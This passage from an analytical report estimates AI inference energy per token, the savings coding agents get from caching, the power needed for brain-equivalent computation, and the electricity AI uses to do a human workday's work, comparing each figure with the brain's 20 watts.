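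Their results also show that a figure in joules per output token means little without the length of the answer. With a small model, a batch of 16 and a 4,000-token context, lengthening the answers to 512 tokens lowered the energy per output token from 7.46 joules to 0.72 but raised the total energy for the batch fivefold.

A model uses more energy per token as its output gets longer, because everything it writes goes into its cache. Yang and Armour let four models write up to 128,000 tokens, and the last 8,000 took 2.0 to 4.9 times as much energy per token as the first 8,000. By then the growing caches had cut the number of instances running at once to 19–37% of what it had been, while the chips still drew 78–94% of their earlier power.

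### Reusing input the model has already read

The 460-watt figure is for an instance that reads 128,000 new tokens, about as much text as a full-length novel, for every 1,000 it writes. At 35 tokens a second, writing 1,000 tokens takes 29 seconds, so the instance starts on another 128,000 new tokens about every half minute. Real agents don't read that much new text. A coding agent, for example, sends a request, runs a command, adds the result to its context and sends nearly the same text again. If the operator has kept the cache from the previous request, the model only has to read the new part.

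Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) show in *AgentX* how common this is. They and their colleagues at SemiAnalysis recorded 393 sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and replayed the pattern of requests on different hardware. In the runs with DeepSeek V4 Pro, a large Chinese open model, the median request had 88,000 tokens of input and 413 of output. When a set-up with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips handled 384 sessions at once, 91% of the input was already in the chips' fast memory and another 1.4% was in the server's ordinary memory.

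If each B300 draws 2 to 2.5 kilowatts all-in, similar to the GB200, the eight chips need 16 to 20 kilowatts, or roughly 40 to 50 watts per agent session. That is around a tenth of the 460 watts, for contexts of comparable length. The comparison is loose because the sessions include pauses while the agents wait for their tools, and the agents may generate text faster or slower than 35 tokens a second.

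Estimates of energy per token show a similar saving from caching. *TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026), a database of published figures on AI energy use, lists estimates by the analyst Simon Couch of 1,950 watt-hours per million output tokens, 390 per million fresh input tokens and 39 per million cached ones. At these rates, a request with 88,000 input tokens and 413 output tokens takes 35 watt-hours if none of the input is cached, and 6.7 if 92% of it is. The saving is about fivefold, but this is uncertain because no provider discloses the energy used to read cached input. Another analyst in the database, Zeke Hausfather, varies that figure from 1% to 25% of the energy for fresh input. Over that range, the same request takes between 4 and 11 watt-hours.

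Caching cannot help with new text. Coding agents often start sub-agents to handle part of a job. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX* notes that a sub-agent begins with a fresh context, so the model has to read its first request in full. The caches also have to stay in memory between requests, taking up space that other instances could use. When SemiAnalysis ran 196 sessions on B200 chips, which have less memory than the B300, the share of input found in fast memory dropped to 73%.

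### The price of speed

The instances described so far write at a modest speed. Some customers want much faster answers, and running smaller batches provides them but uses more energy per token.

Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?*, report how far this can go. They analysed test results for a Rubin rack running DeepSeek R1, an older Chinese model with 671 billion weights, on requests of 8,000 tokens in and 1,000 out. At 300 tokens a second per user, the rack produced 96,446 output tokens a second for each megawatt of provisioned facility power. At 350, it produced 70,703. Converting these figures into power per instance gives:

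| Speed per instance | Joules per output token | Instances per megawatt | Watts per instance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 tokens per second | 10.4 | 321 | 3,100 |
| 350 tokens per second | 14.1 | 202 | 5,000 |

The last 17% increase in speed takes 36% more energy per token and 59% more power per instance. Such speeds are near the hardware's limit. The older GB300 rack could barely reach 300 tokens a second in SemiAnalysis's own tests, and no current rack except Rubin reached 350.

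The cloud company CoreWeave ran the Rubin tests on a pre-production rack, and SemiAnalysis had not verified the results. Ibarra and colleagues expect them to improve as engineers tune the software. The power figure is the amount provisioned, so the actual draw may be lower.

An instance at 300 tokens a second draws about 270 times as much power as the 12-watt Kimi instance, but it also writes 8.6 times as fast. The power ratio depends on energy per token, which is about 31 times as high. This is only a rough guide to how much extra energy speed requires, because the models and chips differ and only the Rubin figure includes the whole facility. If anything, the difference in chips makes the effect of speed look smaller than it is, since Rubin produces more tokens per watt than the GB200 at the same speed.

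### Checking against measured requests

The 12-watt figure comes from a model of a full rack, so it needs comparing with an actual service. The best measurement comes from Google. Elsworth and colleagues recorded the power of the machines that served the Gemini assistant, including idle ones held in reserve, and multiplied it by the data centre's overhead. They then divided the energy by the number of prompts. The median text prompt in May 2025 took 0.24 watt-hours, or 864 joules:

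| Part of the system | Watt-hours per prompt | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators in use | 0.14 | 58% |
| Their processors and memory | 0.06 | 25% |
| Idle machines | 0.02 | 10% |
| Cooling and power losses | 0.02 | 8% |

To calculate the median, Google averaged the energy per prompt for each of its models, ranked the models by that average, and took the figure for the model that served the middle prompt. The result describes an average request to a typical model, and heavy use of the largest models barely affects it.

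The Kimi example uses 0.09 watt-hours per request, or about 0.11 with idle machines and overhead added in Google's proportions. Google's figure is roughly twice that. The gap in efficiency is probably larger, because a typical chat prompt is likely to be shorter than 8,000 tokens in and 1,000 out. Google did not publish the number of tokens. If the median answer has 250 to 500 tokens, the range that Bahi uses for a short chat answer, then Gemini used 1.7 to 3.5 joules per output token. At 35 tokens a second, that is 60 to 120 watts per instance, five to ten times the Kimi figure. Some of the difference comes from older hardware and from the smaller models that help to sort and check prompts, and the rest comes from a working service running less efficiently than an ideal rack.

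Other estimates for ordinary chat are close to Google's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave 0.34 watt-hours for an average ChatGPT query, without explaining what the figure included. Bahi converted 134 published estimates to a common basis that covers servers and facility overhead but leaves out idle machines. Five independent figures for the default versions of ChatGPT and Gemini, or for similar large services, fell between 0.24 and 0.42 watt-hours. A widely quoted estimate of 3 watt-hours dates from 2023 and uses early assumptions about hardware.

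Benchmark results for a single model can differ by more than that. Elsworth and colleagues compare two benchmarks of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. One implies about 1.7 watt-hours per prompt and the other 0.28. Differences in batching can produce such a gap, since some benchmarks run only one request at a time to make their results easier to compare.

Requests that involve more than a short answer take far more energy. Bahi's reference values are 2.9 watt-hours for a chat about a long document and 4.7 (range 1.1 to 34) for an answer from a reasoning model. The reasoning figure is based almost entirely on estimates from one modelling study, but Yang and Armour's measurements support its general size. Yang and Armour gave competition mathematics problems to a wide range of open models. Among the set-ups that solved at least 80%, the chips used 1.5 to 50 watt-hours per correct answer.

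Bahi puts the energy used by a task delegated to an agent at 150 watt-hours, with a range of 60 to 290. That is 440 times the energy of a short chat answer, because one instruction can set off many requests, each with a long context. If the agent spent an hour on the task, its average draw would be 150 watts.

Bahi's agent figures are much weaker evidence than Google's measurement because they come from two people's usage logs, multiplied by estimates of the energy per token. Such estimates can be very uncertain. For a request with 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, Couch's give about 5 watt-hours, more than 50 times the Kimi figure. Couch's estimates are for a leading commercial model, which is probably larger than Kimi K2.6, but size alone is unlikely to explain a gap that wide. Estimates of the energy an agent uses for a task could therefore be wrong by a factor of ten, and as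 Bahi notes, no provider has published measurements for its own leading agents.

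## How many watts does brain-equivalent computation take?

The oldest way to compare a brain with a computer is to estimate how many operations the brain performs per second, then calculate how much power a computer with that capacity would use. The second step is simple division, so nearly all the difficulty is in the first, where serious estimates differ by factors of thousands.

### Counting the brain's operations

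Merkle (1989), in *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain*, started from the energy of a nerve impulse. In an insulated axon, the impulse jumps between gaps in the insulation about a millimetre apart. The membrane acts as a tiny capacitor, which the impulse discharges and the cell then has to recharge. Merkle put its capacitance at 9 × 10⁻¹³ farads per jump and the voltage at 0.11 volts:

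**½ × 9 × 10⁻¹³ F × (0.11 V)² ≈ 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ J per jump**

He took the brain's power as 25 watts and rounded it down to 10, reasoning that much of the energy does no useful computing. Ten watts is enough for 2 × 10¹⁵ jumps a second. To convert jumps into synapse operations, he noted that a person recognises an image in about 100 milliseconds. In that time, a signal travels roughly 100 millimetres and crosses at most 100 synapses, each of which delays it by one millisecond. One synapse per millimetre means about one synapse operation per jump.

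Merkle compared this with two other estimates. Multiplying 10¹⁵ synapses by 10 impulses a second gave 10¹⁶ operations a second. Scaling up from the retina, which he estimated performs 10¹⁰ simple additions a second, gave 10¹² to 10¹⁴. He settled on 10¹³ to 10¹⁶ operations a second. He meant the energy figure as an upper bound, and 10 watts does look high. Lennie's later budget attributes 13% of the cortex's energy to spikes, and the same share of 20 watts would power only 5 × 10¹⁴ jumps a second.

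Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and gave most weight to a count of signals between neurons. His summary, Open Philanthropy's *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, sets out the multiplication:

**10¹⁴–10¹⁵ synapses × 0.1–1 spikes per second × 1–100 FLOP per spike = 10¹³–10¹⁷ FLOP/s**

One FLOP is enough for a simple model of a spike's effect on the receiving neuron, and 100 leaves room for complications. Modelling when each neuron fires gives the same total range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, based on 100 to a million FLOP/s for each of 10¹¹ neurons. Carlsmith guessed that learning also fits within this range, but called this one of the largest uncertainties. Many earlier estimates were higher partly because they assumed that each neuron fires 10 to 200 times a second. Lennie's average of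 0.16 spikes a second per neuron in the cortex supports Carlsmith's lower rates.

Carlsmith also tried scaling up from AI systems that do part of a brain's job. The image-recognition network EfficientNet-B2 needs about 10⁹ FLOP per image, so matching the ten images a second that people can recognise takes 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. Scaling this up to a whole brain requires guessing how much of the visual cortex does comparable work, and Carlsmith described his guesses as "very made-up". His high-end result was 3 × 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Estimates based on networks that predict the retina's output were higher, between 10¹⁶ and 10²⁰ FLOP/s, but he considered them even weaker evidence.

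He concluded from this that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is probably enough, with less than a 10% chance that the job needs more than 10²¹. He compares the exercise to counting the bricks in an old bridge, which shows how many bricks are enough, though a better design might use far fewer.

### Where the exaflop comes from

NIST's *Brain-Inspired Computing Can Help Us Create Faster, More Energy-Efficient Devices* gives Madhavan's figure for the brain, 10¹⁸ FLOP/s (one exaflop), and compares the brain's 20 watts with the 20 megawatts that the Frontier supercomputer needs for the same rate. By these numbers, the brain is a million times more efficient than Frontier.

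When a reader asked in the comments how anyone had measured the brain's exaflop, Madhavan pointed to an appendix in a 2008 report on simulating brains by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Madhavan said the estimates there ranged from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ FLOPS and called the calculations "back of the envelope". The exaflop is the top of that range. At the bottom, the brain's advantage over Frontier would be a thousandfold rather than a millionfold.

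The appendix lists other people's estimates, and the entries that reach 10¹⁸ are weak. One multiplies 10¹¹ neurons by up to 10,000 synapses each and up to 1,000 spikes a second, but Sandberg notes that an average above 3.1 spikes a second would take more energy than the brain uses. Another divides each neuron into 10,000 compartments and allows 1,200 FLOP/s for each. But simulating a compartment takes 1,200 operations per millisecond, not per second, so the product should have been about 10²¹. The main text of the 2008 report also gives 10¹⁸ for a network of spiking neurons, although Carlsmith points out that its inputs multiply to 10¹⁹.

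These figures are also estimates of the computation needed to emulate a particular brain, rather than to do the same work. Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates range from 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a model of groups of neurons to 10⁴³ FLOP/s for one that tracks single molecules. A computer presumably doesn't need to simulate a brain's molecules to do work such as drafting a contract.

The disagreement has not narrowed much since. In *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain*, Ma and Guo (2025) derive an estimate of 6.24 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s from a theory of how neurons cluster. The engineer Eric Drexler gives a much lower figure. He compared AI systems with narrow brain functions and concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s exceeds the brain's basic functional capacity (cited in AI Impacts, 2015).

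### From operations to watts

Nvidia rates an H100 at about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers, and the chip draws 700 watts. Each GPU in a GB200 system has a rating of about 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for 4-bit numbers, at 1,200 watts. If chips ran at exactly these ratings, the brain estimates would convert as follows:

| Brain estimate, FLOP/s | H100, 16-bit | Ratio to 20 W | GB200, 4-bit | Ratio to 20 W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
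| 10¹³ | 7 W | 0.35 | 1.2 W | 0.06 |
| 10¹⁵ | 700 W | 35 | 120 W | 6 |
| 10¹⁷ | 70 kW | 3,500 | 12 kW | 600 |
| 10¹⁸ | 700 kW | 35,000 | 120 kW | 6,000 |

The figures cover only the chips, and total power is a little under twice as much. The ratios compare power in the usual sense only if a machine with the brain's capacity works at a person's speed, which this method assumes.

Across Carlsmith's range alone, from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the GB200 would need between a sixteenth of the brain's power and 600 times as much. The ratio also depends on the machine. An exaflop takes a million times the brain's power on Frontier and 6,000 times on the GB200. Much of that difference comes from numerical precision, since Frontier reached its exaflop with the 64-bit arithmetic that scientific simulations need. Low precision is probably the fairer comparison with the brain. *More than MACs* (Olin-Ammentorp,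 2025) uses an estimate that a synapse's strength carries about 4.7 bits of information.

### What peak ratings hide

A chip serving a single user runs far below its rated speed because it spends most of its time waiting for data from memory. To produce one token with the 70-billion-weight model from Adolf's example, an H100 has to fetch 35 gigabytes, which takes about 11 milliseconds at 3.3 terabytes a second. Each token requires one multiplication and one addition per weight, or 1.4 × 10¹¹ FLOP in total. The chip therefore averages about 1.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, just over 1% of its rating.

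Moving data between memory and processor takes far more energy than the arithmetic itself, according to *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026). *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (2026) gives 0.1 to 5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for the logic in one multiply-and-add, and 10 to 100 picojoules per operation for a complete GPU-class system. If each operation is a multiply-and-add, or two FLOP, then 10¹⁵ FLOP/s takes 5 to 50 kilowatts. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) gives a much higher efficiency of 10¹² to 10¹³ effective FLOP per joule for large-scale inference on recent chips, which would mean 100 watts to 1 kilowatt for the same rate.

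Both ranges look right, but for different workloads. The H100s described earlier that used 3.5 joules per token were running models of around 65 billion weights in batches of eight, which works out to about 54 picojoules per multiply-and-add. The full GB200 rack running Kimi K2.6 uses far less energy per operation. Kimi uses about 32 billion of its trillion weights for each token, and in that example it processes eight input tokens for each output token. Leaving out the arithmetic for attention, those nine tokens take about 5.8 × 10¹¹ FLOP and 0.33 joules, or 1.7 trillion FLOP per joule.

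| Hardware and workload | Watts for 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | Ratio to 20 W |
|---|---|---|
| GB200 at its 4-bit rating | 120 | 6 |
| GB200 rack, full, running Kimi K2.6 | 570 | 29 |
| H100 at its 16-bit rating | 700 | 35 |
| H100s, batches of eight | 27,000 | 1,350 |

Even a full rack needs nearly five times the power that the chip's rating implies. The rack's other equipment accounts for a factor of roughly 1.7, and idle arithmetic units account for the remaining factor of roughly 2.8. With small batches, an older chip can fall short of its rating by a factor of almost 40.

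### Krauss's ten terawatts

In *What, Me Worry?*, the physicist Lawrence Krauss (2015) used this kind of comparison to argue that machines would not rival human minds soon. He wrote that a computer with the storage and processing capability of a human mind would need more than 10 terawatts, within a factor of two of all the power humanity used. He estimated that the brain uses 10 watts, which left a gap of a factor of a trillion. By his account, computing efficiency was doubling about every three years, so closing the gap would take 40 doublings, or 120 years.

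Krauss did not explain where the 10 terawatts came from, so Sandberg worked backwards. The world's computers at the time used an average of about 25 nanojoules (billionths of a joule) per operation. At that rate, 10 terawatts supports 4 × 10²⁰ operations a second, and more efficient GPUs would raise the figure to 10²². Few estimates of the brain's computation go that high. Sandberg added that GPUs could already transcribe speech fairly well. Speech is a small part of what a brain does, but hardly as little as the hundred-billionth that such a large estimate would imply. He also cited research that found efficiency doubling every 1.57 years, which cuts Krauss's 120 years to 63.

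The average of 25 nanojoules per operation also raises the estimate a lot, because it includes many old and inefficient machines. Sandberg mentions that Nvidia's Titan X, a graphics card of the time, used 0.04 nanojoules per operation. Replacing the implied 4 × 10²⁰ operations per second with Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ reduces Krauss's 10 terawatts to 25 megawatts. Using Titan X cards as well reduces it to 40 kilowatts, which is still 2,000 times a brain's power but was well within the reach of a small company in 2015.

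Sandberg's general objection was that assuming a number of operations and then calculating the energy "will give you any answer you want". He had once done this himself, using 10²² to 10²⁵ FLOP/s "just to be on the safe side". At the H100's rated efficiency, 10¹³ FLOP/s takes 7 watts and 10²⁵ takes 7 terawatts. Published estimates can therefore be chosen to show that AI needs less power than a brain or more than a civilisation can supply.

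### Does AI need the brain's operations at all?

Sandberg's deeper objection was that engineers who build an AI from scratch don't have to reproduce the firing of neurons, so its energy use need not follow the brain's. This applies even if neuroscientists agree on a number.

Part of his case is that simpler neuron models need less computation. A detailed simulation of a neuron's ion currents takes about 1,200 FLOP per millisecond, while a simplified model by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich takes 13 and may capture the behaviour that matters. Specialised hardware can save another factor of ten or a hundred. He put more weight on the level at which a system does a task. A computer sorts a list of a thousand items in microseconds, while a person needs about an hour because people have to sort with slow, general-purpose thought, though a circuit of neurons wired for sorting could do it quickly.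 On this view, the brain's 20 watts shows that such an efficient system is possible but gives engineers little information about how much power a different design would need.

He wrote this in 2016, before large language models, which provide a good test. A Kimi K2.6 instance generating 35 tokens a second performs about 2 × 10¹² FLOP/s to write its output, or 2 × 10¹³ FLOP/s counting the computation it uses to read its input. That is at most 2% of Carlsmith's central estimate for a brain, and the instance writes faster than most people can read.

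Energy per word gives a similar result. Olin-Ammentorp divides the brain's 20 watts by a typical speaking rate of 200 words a minute to get 6 joules per word. Twelve language models running on Nvidia data-centre chips used less energy per word, even assuming a cautious two tokens per word. But a speaker's brain is also seeing, listening and controlling a body, and a model may write many words of reasoning for each word of its answer.

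A fairer test counts the operations needed to finish a task. GPT-5 used up to a million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour, or about 280 tokens for each second the person would work. OpenAI has not published the model's size, but if it needs ten times as much arithmetic per token as Kimi, writing tokens at that rate takes 1.8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, less than a fifth of Carlsmith's figure. Reading long inputs takes additional computation, which could bring the total close to Carlsmith's figure. So for work that models can already do, Sandberg seems to be right that the operations needn't match the brain's.

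Sandberg's argument removes a reason to expect AI to use as much energy as a brain-sized simulation, but fewer operations do not guarantee that AI will use less energy than a brain. At the full rack's efficiency, running 1.8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s takes about 100 watts, five times a brain's power.

It is also hard to test on work that AI cannot yet do. Carlsmith reports that Paul Christiano, a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, expected the brain to be nearly as efficient as possible at some tasks that use most of its resources. An AI that matched people at everything would then need something like the brain's full computation for those tasks, even if it needed less for others. Carlsmith did not investigate the claim, but it is probably the best reason to keep considering brain-based estimates.

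### Energy per synaptic operation

Olin-Ammentorp also compares the energy efficiency of single operations. This avoids the question of how many operations thinking requires. The comparison treats a spike's arrival at a synapse as equivalent to one multiplication in an artificial neural network:

**10¹⁴–10¹⁵ synapses × 0.7 spikes per second ÷ 20 W ≈ 3.5–35 trillion operations per second per watt**

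Most of the 170 AI accelerators in a published survey fell below the low end of the brain's range, though some chips that use 4- or 8-bit whole numbers approached or passed it. Counting a multiply-and-add as one operation, the H100 is rated at 0.7 trillion operations per second per watt at 16-bit precision, and the GB200 at 4.2 trillion at 4-bit. The GB200's rating just reaches the brain's range, but the full rack running Kimi achieves only about 0.9 trillion.

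The brain still seems to use less energy per operation, but its score depends on how often neurons fire. With Lennie's rate of 0.16 spikes a second instead of 0.7, the brain's range falls to between 0.8 and 8 trillion, and the GB200's rating is in the middle of that range. A brain that did the same thinking with fewer spikes would score worse, although most engineers would call it the better design. Olin-Ammentorp accepts that equating a synapse with a multiplication is reductive, and considers memory, batching and learning more important than energy per operation.

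The chips come close to the brain's efficiency only when they batch requests, so that many users share each fetch of the weights. The brain responds quickly while handling only one person's thoughts, and it doesn't need batching because its synapses both store and process information.

The gap in memory is even wider. At 4.7 bits per synapse, the brain stores between 59 and 590 terabytes, while the largest accelerator in the survey holds 288 gigabytes. One H100 has the 10¹⁵ FLOP/s that Carlsmith thinks is probably enough, but storing that much information would take roughly 740 to 7,400 H100s, with a combined rating of 0.5 to 5 megawatts. Memory would therefore determine how much power a machine needed to copy the brain synapse by synapse, and an estimate based on FLOP/s would be far too low. Current AI models need much less memory because they are much smaller. Kimi's weights take up 500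 gigabytes, less than a hundredth of the lower estimate for a brain.

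## How much energy does AI use to do a day of human work?

Comparing AI with the brain by finished work is simpler than starting from the brain's operations, which requires guessing how much computation thinking takes. This method compares the electricity an AI system uses to produce what a person produces in an eight-hour day (a workday-equivalent) with the 0.16 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a brain uses in that time.

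Four estimates of the energy AI uses to do a day of human work range from 0.06 kWh to 20 kWh, or from less than half to about 125 times the energy a brain uses. They differ largely because they count different things. On a common basis, most of the evidence falls between about 0.5 and 5 kWh, which is 3 to 30 times the brain's energy.

### Four estimates

Epoch AI's estimate, from October 2025, divides everything OpenAI's chips produced by what one person would produce. Epoch AI worked out the total in two ways. The chips could perform about 10²⁵ FLOP a day, and GPT-5 probably needed 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token, which gives 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. ChatGPT's traffic suggested about 20 trillion, from 4 billion messages at perhaps 4,000 tokens each, plus a quarter as much again from developers. Set against human thinking speed and METR's software tasks, the combined figure of 19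 trillion gave the median of 7 million workers. An H100's all-in power of about 1.3 kilowatts turns that into energy:

**480,000 chips × 1.3 kW × 24 hours ÷ 7 million workers ≈ 2.1 kWh**

That is 13 times the brain's energy. Across Epoch AI's 90% interval for the number of workers, the energy ranges from 0.05 to 37 kWh. The central figure may be slightly high, because some of OpenAI's chips were newer ones that do more work per watt.

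The blogger caseymilkweed estimates that an hour of expert labour takes half an hour on an H100. At the same all-in power, that comes to 5.2 kWh a day, or 33 times the brain's energy. The estimate is based on prices: in METR's study, about $80 of model use replaced 13 hours of human work, or roughly $6 an hour, and Amazon's cloud service charged about twice that for an hour on an H100. If the chip rented for $3 an hour, $6 would buy two hours and the estimate would rise to 21 kWh. But part of the $6 is the model company's profit, and counting it as chip rental inflates the estimate.

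A model from 2026 also works backwards from what customers pay:

**12 million tokens × $1.40 per million × 60% × 12% ÷ $0.06 per kWh ≈ 20 kWh**

The 60% is the share of revenue that AI companies spend on running their models. In the first half of 2025, for example, OpenAI spent $2.5 billion to deliver $4.3 billion of services. The 12% is electricity's share of that spending. The token count draws on examples from SemiAnalysis, whose staff spent roughly $7 to $30 on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 for work that would take an analyst eight hours. The result depends heavily on these inputs. An earlier version of the calculation used 140 million tokens at $5 per million, which would give 840 kWh with the same percentages.

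The lowest estimate comes from office work. *GDPval* (2025) compares AI models with industry experts on professional tasks. According to *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an expert takes 404 minutes per task, and the expert's brain uses 135 watt-hours in that time. An AI agent needs a few minutes and an estimated 75,000 to 600,000 tokens, which take 50 to 500 watt-hours to process. The Climate Brink's *The real energy use of agentic AI* cites a white paper by the company Watershed that gives the same energy range for an agent that calls a leading model 5 to 50 times. At that rate, an AI agent would use 0.06 to 0.6 kWh to do the work an expert does in eight hours.

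| Starting point | Tokens per workday-equivalent | kWh | Ratio to the brain | Joules per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's chips (Epoch AI) | 2.7 million | 2.1 (0.05–37) | 13 (0.3–230) | 2.8 |
| Chip time (caseymilkweed) | not used | 5.2 | 33 | – |
| Token prices | 12 million | 20 | 126 | 6 |
| Office tasks | 90,000–710,000 | 0.06–0.6 | 0.4–3.7 | 2.4–3 |

### What counts as a token

The token counts in the table do not measure the same thing, because some include the text that an agent resends to the model at every step. *Re-Reading Is Not Free* (Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten weeks of one engineer's work with Claude Code. Of 993 million tokens, 94.8% were cached text that the model had already processed and 0.4% were output, or about 260 cached tokens read for every token written.

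The price-based estimate counts all of these. SemiAnalysis reported about 300 input tokens for each output token in its own use of Claude Code. At that ratio, 12 million tokens include about 40,000 output tokens, a sixth of the 240,000 a person gets through in a day at thinking speed. Epoch AI, by contrast, priced the tokens from METR's tasks at the output rate, so its 0.8 to 8 million tokens a day appear to be text that GPT-5 wrote, most of it probably hidden reasoning.

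The tasks differ too. METR's are software problems, GDPval's are professional deliverables such as reports, and SemiAnalysis's analysts were building financial models and turning spreadsheets into dashboards. Agents already do all of these fairly well. Work that depends on long experience or fine judgement may need many more tokens per day, but nobody has good data on it. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) finds that even within agentic coding, a few tasks use far more tokens than the rest. Agents' predictions of their own token use correlated only weakly to moderately with the real figures.

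Long jobs also use more energy than the same hours split into short ones. In the engineer's sessions, the cached text read at each step grew 5.3-fold over a session, but only 1.4-fold within a single task. Vartziotis and colleagues estimate that starting each task with an empty context would have cut energy use by about 60%. They treat this as an upper limit, because an agent that starts afresh may have to look things up again. Multiplying the energy of a one-hour task by eight therefore probably understates the energy of one eight-hour job.

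### Why six joules per token looks too high

The price-based estimate is 6 joules per token, including cached tokens. The full rack running the open model Kimi K2.6 used 0.33 joules per output token and processed eight input tokens for each output token. That is 0.037 joules per token when input and output are both counted, about 160 times less than the price-based estimate.

Part of the gap comes from using two different electricity prices. Electricity's 12% share is based on figures for a one-gigawatt data centre that costs $35 billion to build and uses $1.3 billion of electricity a year. A gigawatt running all year supplies 8.76 billion kWh, so that bill implies a price of about 15 cents per kWh. The model converts dollars into energy at 6 cents. With the building cost spread over four years, using 6 cents throughout reduces electricity's share to about 6% and halves the estimate.

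Prices and profits could account for much more. SemiAnalysis put its average price at $0.99 per million tokens, below the model's $1.40. The 60% cost share is an average over whole companies, which also serve free users and discounted subscribers, so tokens sold at full price probably earn a better margin. The Chinese company DeepSeek calculated that its daily running costs were $87,000 against a theoretical revenue of $562,000, a share of about 15%. Making these changes one after another gives:

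| Change to the price-based estimate | kWh per workday-equivalent | Joules per token |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 6.0 |
| Electricity at 6 cents in both steps | 9.5 | 2.9 |
| Tokens at $0.99 per million | 6.7 | 2.0 |
| Running costs at 15% of revenue | 1.7 | 0.5 |

The last step is the weakest, because DeepSeek's revenue figure assumed that every user paid full price. The result of 0.5 joules is still 14 times the Kimi figure, but leading commercial models could plausibly use that much more energy. They are probably larger (Epoch AI guessed that GPT-5 uses 50 to 300 billion weights for each token, against Kimi's 32 billion), agents' contexts are often more than ten times as long as the 8,000 tokens in the Kimi example, and no real service runs its racks at full capacity all day. Caching has the opposite effect, since most of an agent's tokens take much less energy than the fresh input in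 that example.

The software developer Simon Couch estimated in *Electricity use of AI coding agents* (2026) that his use of Claude Code took about 75 watt-hours per dollar of tokens, whereas the price-based model implies 1,200. Couch scaled his figure to Anthropic's annual revenue of about $10 billion and got 85 megawatts for inference. Josh You of Epoch AI had separately estimated more than 80 megawatts. At 1,200 watt-hours per dollar, the same revenue would imply about 1,400 megawatts. Anthropic's total capacity at the time was above 1,000 megawatts, and it also had to cover training. So the price-based model probably overstates energy per dollar by several times.

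### What engineers' logs show

Coding agents record how many tokens they use, which removes one of the guesses and leaves the conversion from tokens into energy.

Couch called his calculation "napkin math". He derived the energy per token from Epoch AI's estimate that a request with 100,000 input tokens and about 530 output tokens takes 40 watt-hours. He assumed that output, fresh input and cached input use energy in proportion to Anthropic's prices for them. His median session had 24 requests and used 41 watt-hours. On a median day, he ran two or three agents at a time for a few hours, and they used 1.3 kWh.

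The climate scientist Zeke Hausfather logged eight weeks of heavier AI use and described the results in The Climate Brink. His 1,138 prompts set off more than 14,000 calls to the model. Three published methods of converting tokens to energy put his use between 70 and 330 kWh, with a best estimate of 170 kWh.

| Log | Tokens | kWh per day of use | Ratio to the brain | Joules per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
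| Couch | 592,000 in the median session | 1.3 | 8 | 0.25 |
| The Climate Brink | 3.2 billion in eight weeks | 3.0 (1.2–5.9) | 19 | 0.19 |
| Vartziotis and colleagues, output only | 0.99 billion in ten weeks | 0.19 | 1.2 | 0.04 |
| Vartziotis and colleagues, cached text included | 0.99 billion in ten weeks | 4.9 | 31 | 0.9 |

Hausfather's average includes weekends, so his figure for a working day would be higher.

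The last two rows cover the same ten weeks. EcoLogits, an existing tool, calculates the chips' energy from output tokens alone and gives a total of about 10 kWh. Vartziotis and colleagues built a second estimator that adds the energy of rereading the stored context for every token the model generates. It gives about 250 kWh, about 90% of which comes from the rereading.

The higher figure is probably an overestimate. Vartziotis and colleagues' estimator builds on a model that had been tested only on requests with 500 input and 500 output tokens, while the engineer's contexts were hundreds of times longer. When they substituted the energy an H100 uses to stream data from memory, the total fell by a factor of 3.2. They place their figures at or towards the high end of the plausible range.

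Measurements on real hardware support a lower energy figure for cached text. In *Long Live the Librarian!*, Cho, Choi and colleagues (2026) ran coding agents on Nvidia's B200 chip and estimated how much each kind of token added to the chip's energy use. For a model with 27 billion weights, an output token used 3.5 joules, a fresh input token 0.034 and a cached one 0.002. At these rates, the engineer's ten weeks would use about 4.5 kWh, only 12% of it for cached text. This total covers only the GPU, and the model is probably much smaller than the ones the engineer used. The tested model also belongs to the Qwen family, and some recent Qwen models use unusually little energy on long contexts because most of their layers keep a fixed amount of information regardless of the text's length. Even so, the result suggests that the true total is well below 250 kWh.

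At 0.19 to 0.9 joules per token, processing the 12 million tokens in the price-based estimate would take 0.6 to 3 kWh per workday-equivalent, or 4 to 19 times the brain's energy. Epoch AI's central estimate of 2.1 kWh is inside that range.

The logs alone can't answer the question, because they record energy per day of *use* rather than per day's worth of human work. If an engineer's agents do two days' worth of work in one day, the energy per day of work is half the logged figure. Heavy users also consume far more than these three. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the median researcher there was using over $600 of inference a day by mid-August, at the prices outside customers pay. At Couch's 75 watt-hours per dollar, that is 45 kWh, about 280 times a brain's energy, though his conversion may not suit OpenAI's models. The research organisation as a whole ran its agents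 for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour. Dividing 45 kWh by 3.1 suggests roughly 15 kWh per agent-workday, but this mixes a median with an overall total. It also measures how long the agents ran, which may be very different from how much they got done.

### Energy measurements of coding agents

Several groups measured agents' electricity use directly in 2026. Most used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which the agent must fix a real bug in an open-source Python project. All ran models small enough to fit on one or two GPUs.

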